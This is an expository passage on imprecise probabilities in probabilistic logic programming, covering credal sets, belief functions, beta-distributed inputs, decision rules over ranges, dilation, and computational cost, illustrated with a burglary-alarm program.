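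A programmer who does have a preference can state it. Azzolini, Mazzotta and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, extend the credal semantics so that only the best models count. Their running example, before any preferences, is:

```
0.2::a.
0.3::b.
q :- a.
q ; nq :- b.
```

The last line means that if b is true, then q or nq is true. The four choices of facts are:

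| a | b | probability | q is true in |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0.56 | no model |
| false | true | 0.24 | one of two models |
| true | false | 0.14 | the only model |
| true | true | 0.06 | the only model |

The probability of q is at least 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.2 and at most 0.2 + 0.24 = 0.44. Adding a penalty for nq would remove the second model in the second row and make the probability exactly 0.44. A penalty for q would make it exactly 0.2.

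All the numbers in these programs are exact, so the credal semantics does not seem to help an owner who is unsure of a number. But the same kind of rule can express a burglary rate between 0.001 and 0.02:

```
0.001::break_in.
0.01902::unclear.
burglary :- break_in.
burglary ; quiet :- unclear.
```

A burglary happens in every model if break_in is true, which has probability 0.001. It happens in at least one model if either fact is true, which has probability 1 − 0.999 × 0.98098 = 0.02. The programmer has replaced one exact number with two, and with the rest of the alarm program unchanged, the probability of a burglary given the alarm again ranges from 0.131 to 0.754.

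### Belief functions

Evidence sometimes supports a group of possibilities without favouring any of them. For example, the classifier on the road-watching drone that Azzolini and colleagues discuss may recognise a passenger vehicle but not its make. They handle such evidence with belief functions, which they explain using an urn in which 30 per cent of the balls are red, 10 per cent are blue, and the other 60 per cent are blue or yellow in unknown proportions.

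A mass function assigns 0.3 to {red}, 0.1 to {blue} and 0.6 to the group {blue, yellow}, without dividing the 0.6. The belief in a statement is the total mass of the groups that guarantee it. Its plausibility is the total mass of the groups that allow it:

| the ball is | belief | plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| blue | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| yellow | 0 | 0.6 |
| not blue | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| blue or yellow | 0.7 | 0.7 |

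Belief in "blue" and belief in "not blue" add up to only 0.4. The remaining 0.6 belongs to a choice of facts with two models, one in which the ball is blue and one in which it is yellow, so it counts toward neither belief. Cozman and Mauá prove that lower probabilities in the credal semantics always behave like belief functions.

Azzolini and colleagues add such masses to logic programs and work out a query about two urns. It is true if the ball from the first urn is blue or the ball from a second urn is orange, which has a probability of exactly 0.3. They split the query into three cases that exclude one another, multiply the ranges in each case and add the results:

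| case | first urn | second urn | product |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue, not orange | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.07 to 0.49 |
| not blue, orange | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| blue, orange | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| **total** | | | **0.19 to 0.97** |

This range is much too wide. The upper total is calculated with 70 per cent of the first urn's balls blue in two of the rows and 90 per cent not blue in the third, which is impossible for a single urn. If x is the share of blue balls in that urn, the query has probability 0.3 + 0.7x. Since x lies between 0.1 and 0.7, the correct range is 0.37 to 0.79.

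Splitting the query into "orange" and "blue but not orange" instead would also have given 0.3 + (0.07 to 0.49), or 0.37 to 0.79. Under one of the paper's theorems, the split should make no difference, but the proof assumes that belief in an event and belief in its negation add up to 1, and for the blue balls they add up to 0.4. An implementation would have to keep track of which ranges describe the same urn, just as the owner has to keep track of the burglary rate.

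### Probabilities for probabilities

A range does not distinguish between the values inside it. A second-order probability does, by stating how probable each value of an input is. Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables*, let a programmer label a fact with a beta distribution, the kind of curve that justifies pseudocounts. If the distribution has mean μ and the weight of s observations, its variance is:

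variance = μ(1 − μ) / (s + 1)

If an owner puts the burglary rate at 0.01 with the weight of 200 nights, the rate has a standard deviation of 0.0070. The slope of the answer with respect to this rate is 24.2, so the answer's standard deviation is about 24.2 × 0.0070 = 0.17. With the weight of 2,000 nights, it would be 0.05. The answer is 0.603 in both cases.

The 2018 method had the same weakness as interval arithmetic. To compute a posterior, it divided one uncertain probability by another as if they were unrelated, although both depended on the same inputs. *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) corrects this by tracking how the quantities vary together throughout the calculation. Its example is another burglary program, in which a neighbour, John, may hear the alarm and phone. The burglary rate has a mean of 0.1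 and the weight of 20 observations, and the other inputs are even less certain. If John phones, the probability of a burglary is 0.357, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

Cerutti and colleagues tested both methods on a program about smoking among friends. They chose true input probabilities at random, let each method see a limited number of observations of each input, and compared the error it predicted for its answers with the error it made:

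| observations | actual error | predicted, 2018 method | predicted, 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.141 | 0.102 |
| 50 | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.036 |

The answers were equally accurate, but only the new method predicted their accuracy well. All the observations were complete, so the test does not cover logs with missing facts. It also does not cover mistakes in the rules, since the methods used the same program that produced the data.

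Beta distributions usually give narrower results than ranges because they assign a low probability to every input being wrong in the worst direction. The owner's four narrowed ranges gave an answer between 0.381 and 0.822. If each range instead covers about two standard deviations either side of the estimate, and the errors are independent, the answer lies roughly between 0.47 and 0.74. If all four estimates come from the same overconfident technician, the errors are not independent, and the wider range is safer to use.

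The two approaches also differ when someone has to act immediately. With a beta distribution for the burglary rate, the owner can use its mean and decide on the basis of 0.603. The spread matters only if there is time to collect more evidence, as Cheeseman argued with the box that prints digits. A credal set has no mean, so the owner would need another way to decide.

A beta distribution requires more knowledge than a range. Unless the programmer specifies otherwise, Cerutti and colleagues start each input with a uniform distribution that carries the weight of two observations. If nobody has observed what earthquakes do to the alarm, trips_e therefore has a mean of 0.5, the same number that the principle of indifference gives.

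### Where the end points come from

An owner who cannot justify 0.01 may find it just as hard to justify a range from 0.001 to 0.02. Suppes's doubt that anyone can measure a belief exactly also applies to the ends of a range. Raising the lower end from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the lower end of the answer from 0.131 to 0.231.

Defenders can reply that a range is easier to get right than an exact number. The burglary rate is almost certainly not exactly 0.01, but it may well lie between 0.001 and 0.02. Unlike with an exact number, an owner who is unsure of an end point can err on the safe side by moving it outwards, which makes the answer vaguer but not wrong.

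Sometimes the end points follow from records rather than guesses. The town's burglary counts allowed any rate from 0 to 0.04 for a house with a dog near the station, and so a burglary probability from 0 to 0.862 when the alarm rings. This range accurately reflects what the records establish, but it is so wide that it is nearly useless.

### Deciding with a range

Whether a wide range is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose calling the police when there is no burglary costs the owner \$100, and ignoring a burglary costs \$1,000. If the probability of a burglary is p, calling costs 100(1 − p) dollars on average and ignoring the alarm costs 1,000p. Calling is cheaper whenever p is above 0.091. The owner's range for p, from 0.131 to 0.754, lies entirely above that, so they should call, and a more precise burglary rate would not change the decision.

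Now suppose that ignoring a burglary also costs only \$100, because the house is almost empty. Calling is then cheaper only if p is above 0.5, which is inside the range. An exact 0.603 would settle the matter, but the range leaves several options:

- **Prepare for the worst.** Calling costs up to \$86.90 on average, if p is 0.131, and ignoring the alarm costs up to \$75.40, if p is 0.754. The owner should ignore it.
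- **Reject only what is worse throughout the range.** Neither action is, so both remain acceptable and the owner has to choose on other grounds.
- **Use the middle of the range.** The midpoint is 0.44, so the owner should ignore the alarm. But the midpoint of the burglary rates, 0.0105, gives 0.614, so they should call.

The first rule gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on the end points. If the lowest burglary rate were 0.0025 instead of 0.001, calling would cost at most \$72.70, and the owner should call under the same rule. Using the third rule amounts to choosing an exact number, with no better justification than the original 0.01.

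The second rule best reflects what the owner knows. Defenders of credal sets think it is useful that the rule does not select an action here, because this shows that the owner's information does not settle the choice and that checking the security camera first might. This helps if there is a camera and time to check it. Otherwise, the owner has to choose on some basis other than the range.

### When evidence widens a range

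The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' theorem to each distribution in it, but with some sets, no evidence can narrow the result. Suppose the owner lets the burglary rate be anything from 0 to 1, to express the complete ignorance that Norton described. Rates of 0 and 1 don't change when the alarm rings, so the updated range still runs from 0 to 1. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) lists this problem, called belief inertia, as one of two well-known difficulties with credal sets. A range with endpoints strictly between 0 and 1 avoids it. If the rate is between 0.0001 and 0.5, three independent pieces of evidence as strong as the alarm raise every value in the range above 0.99.

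The other difficulty is dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines it as a case where the range for a statement becomes wider whichever result an observation has. Two coins are enough to produce it. One coin is fair, and the other is bent and lands heads with an unknown probability u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both, independently. The probability that they match is

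0.5 × u + 0.5 × (1 − u) = 0.5

whatever u is. Now suppose the fair coin turns out to be heads. The coins match only if the bent coin is also heads, so the probability of a match is u, anywhere from 0 to 1. If the fair coin is tails, the probability is 1 − u, which could also be anything from 0 to 1. An exact probability has become completely uncertain, and the observer could have predicted this before looking.

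Something similar can happen to the owner. Suppose all four numbers in the alarm program are exact, so the ringing alarm gives a burglary probability of 0.603. The neighbour phones in response to a ringing alarm with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and this range is the same whether or not there is a burglary. What the call reveals depends on what "the same" means:

| what the owner knows | answer, neighbour phones | answer, neighbour does not phone |
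|---|---|---|
| one unknown probability applies in both cases | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| only the range is the same in both cases | 0.487 to 0.708 | 0.378 to 0.791 |

In the second row, the neighbour might phone with probability 0.8 during a burglary and 0.5 otherwise, or the other way round. The call could therefore multiply the odds of a burglary by anything from 0.625 to 1.6. *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* (2010) works through a chain of three variables with this structure. It calls the first row's condition strong independence and the second row's weaker condition epistemic irrelevance. It finds dilation under epistemic irrelevance as soon as the last variable has a range instead of an exact probability.

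This example supports a common defence of dilation, that the wider range reveals existing ignorance. An owner who does not know whether the neighbour can tell burglars from tremors also does not know what the call means. If the neighbour can hear only the alarm, the owner should use the stronger condition, and the dilation disappears. The same defence applies to the coins. The original 0.5 came entirely from the fair coin, and once that coin has landed, the probability depends only on the bent one.

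The defence explains why the range widens but does not solve the practical problem. Someone who would bet on a match at even odds before looking might refuse the same bet afterwards, whichever side the fair coin shows. They may then prefer not to look, even though looking takes no money or effort. A defender can recommend deciding in advance how to respond to each result, but the owner may not have thought about the neighbour before the telephone rings.

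*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to explore other ways of updating that can narrow a range instead. But *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* points out that a range that narrows whatever the observation should be just as unsettling. If every possible result would make the owner more certain, they could claim that certainty without observing anything.

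### The cost in computation

The alarm program needs only two runs for its four ranges, because we can easily see which end of each range makes a burglary more likely. In a larger program, increasing an input may raise the answer under some values of the other inputs and lower it under others. If each input belongs to a single fact, the extreme answers still occur at the ends of the ranges, but finding them by trial could mean testing every combination of ends, which is over a million for twenty ranges. Cerutti and colleagues describe an algorithm for networks of two-valued variables that avoids searching through the whole network, but the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the number of parents a variable has.

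The credal semantics can also require more computation. In an ordinary program without logical variables, the software can quickly check whether a query is true under a given choice of facts, and the difficulty is the number of choices. When one choice can have many models, each check becomes a search, because the software has to find out whether the query is true in all of them. Cozman and Mauá prove that this puts the problem in a class that computer scientists believe to be harder. Programs whose rules contain no loops through "not", such as the alarm program, avoid the extra work because each choice has only one model.

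Beta distributions take less computation. Cerutti and colleagues report that using them takes only modestly longer than using exact probabilities. The simplest alternative is to draw random values for all the inputs and run the program repeatedly, but in their test this took more than 200 runs to describe the uncertainty about as well as a single run of their method.
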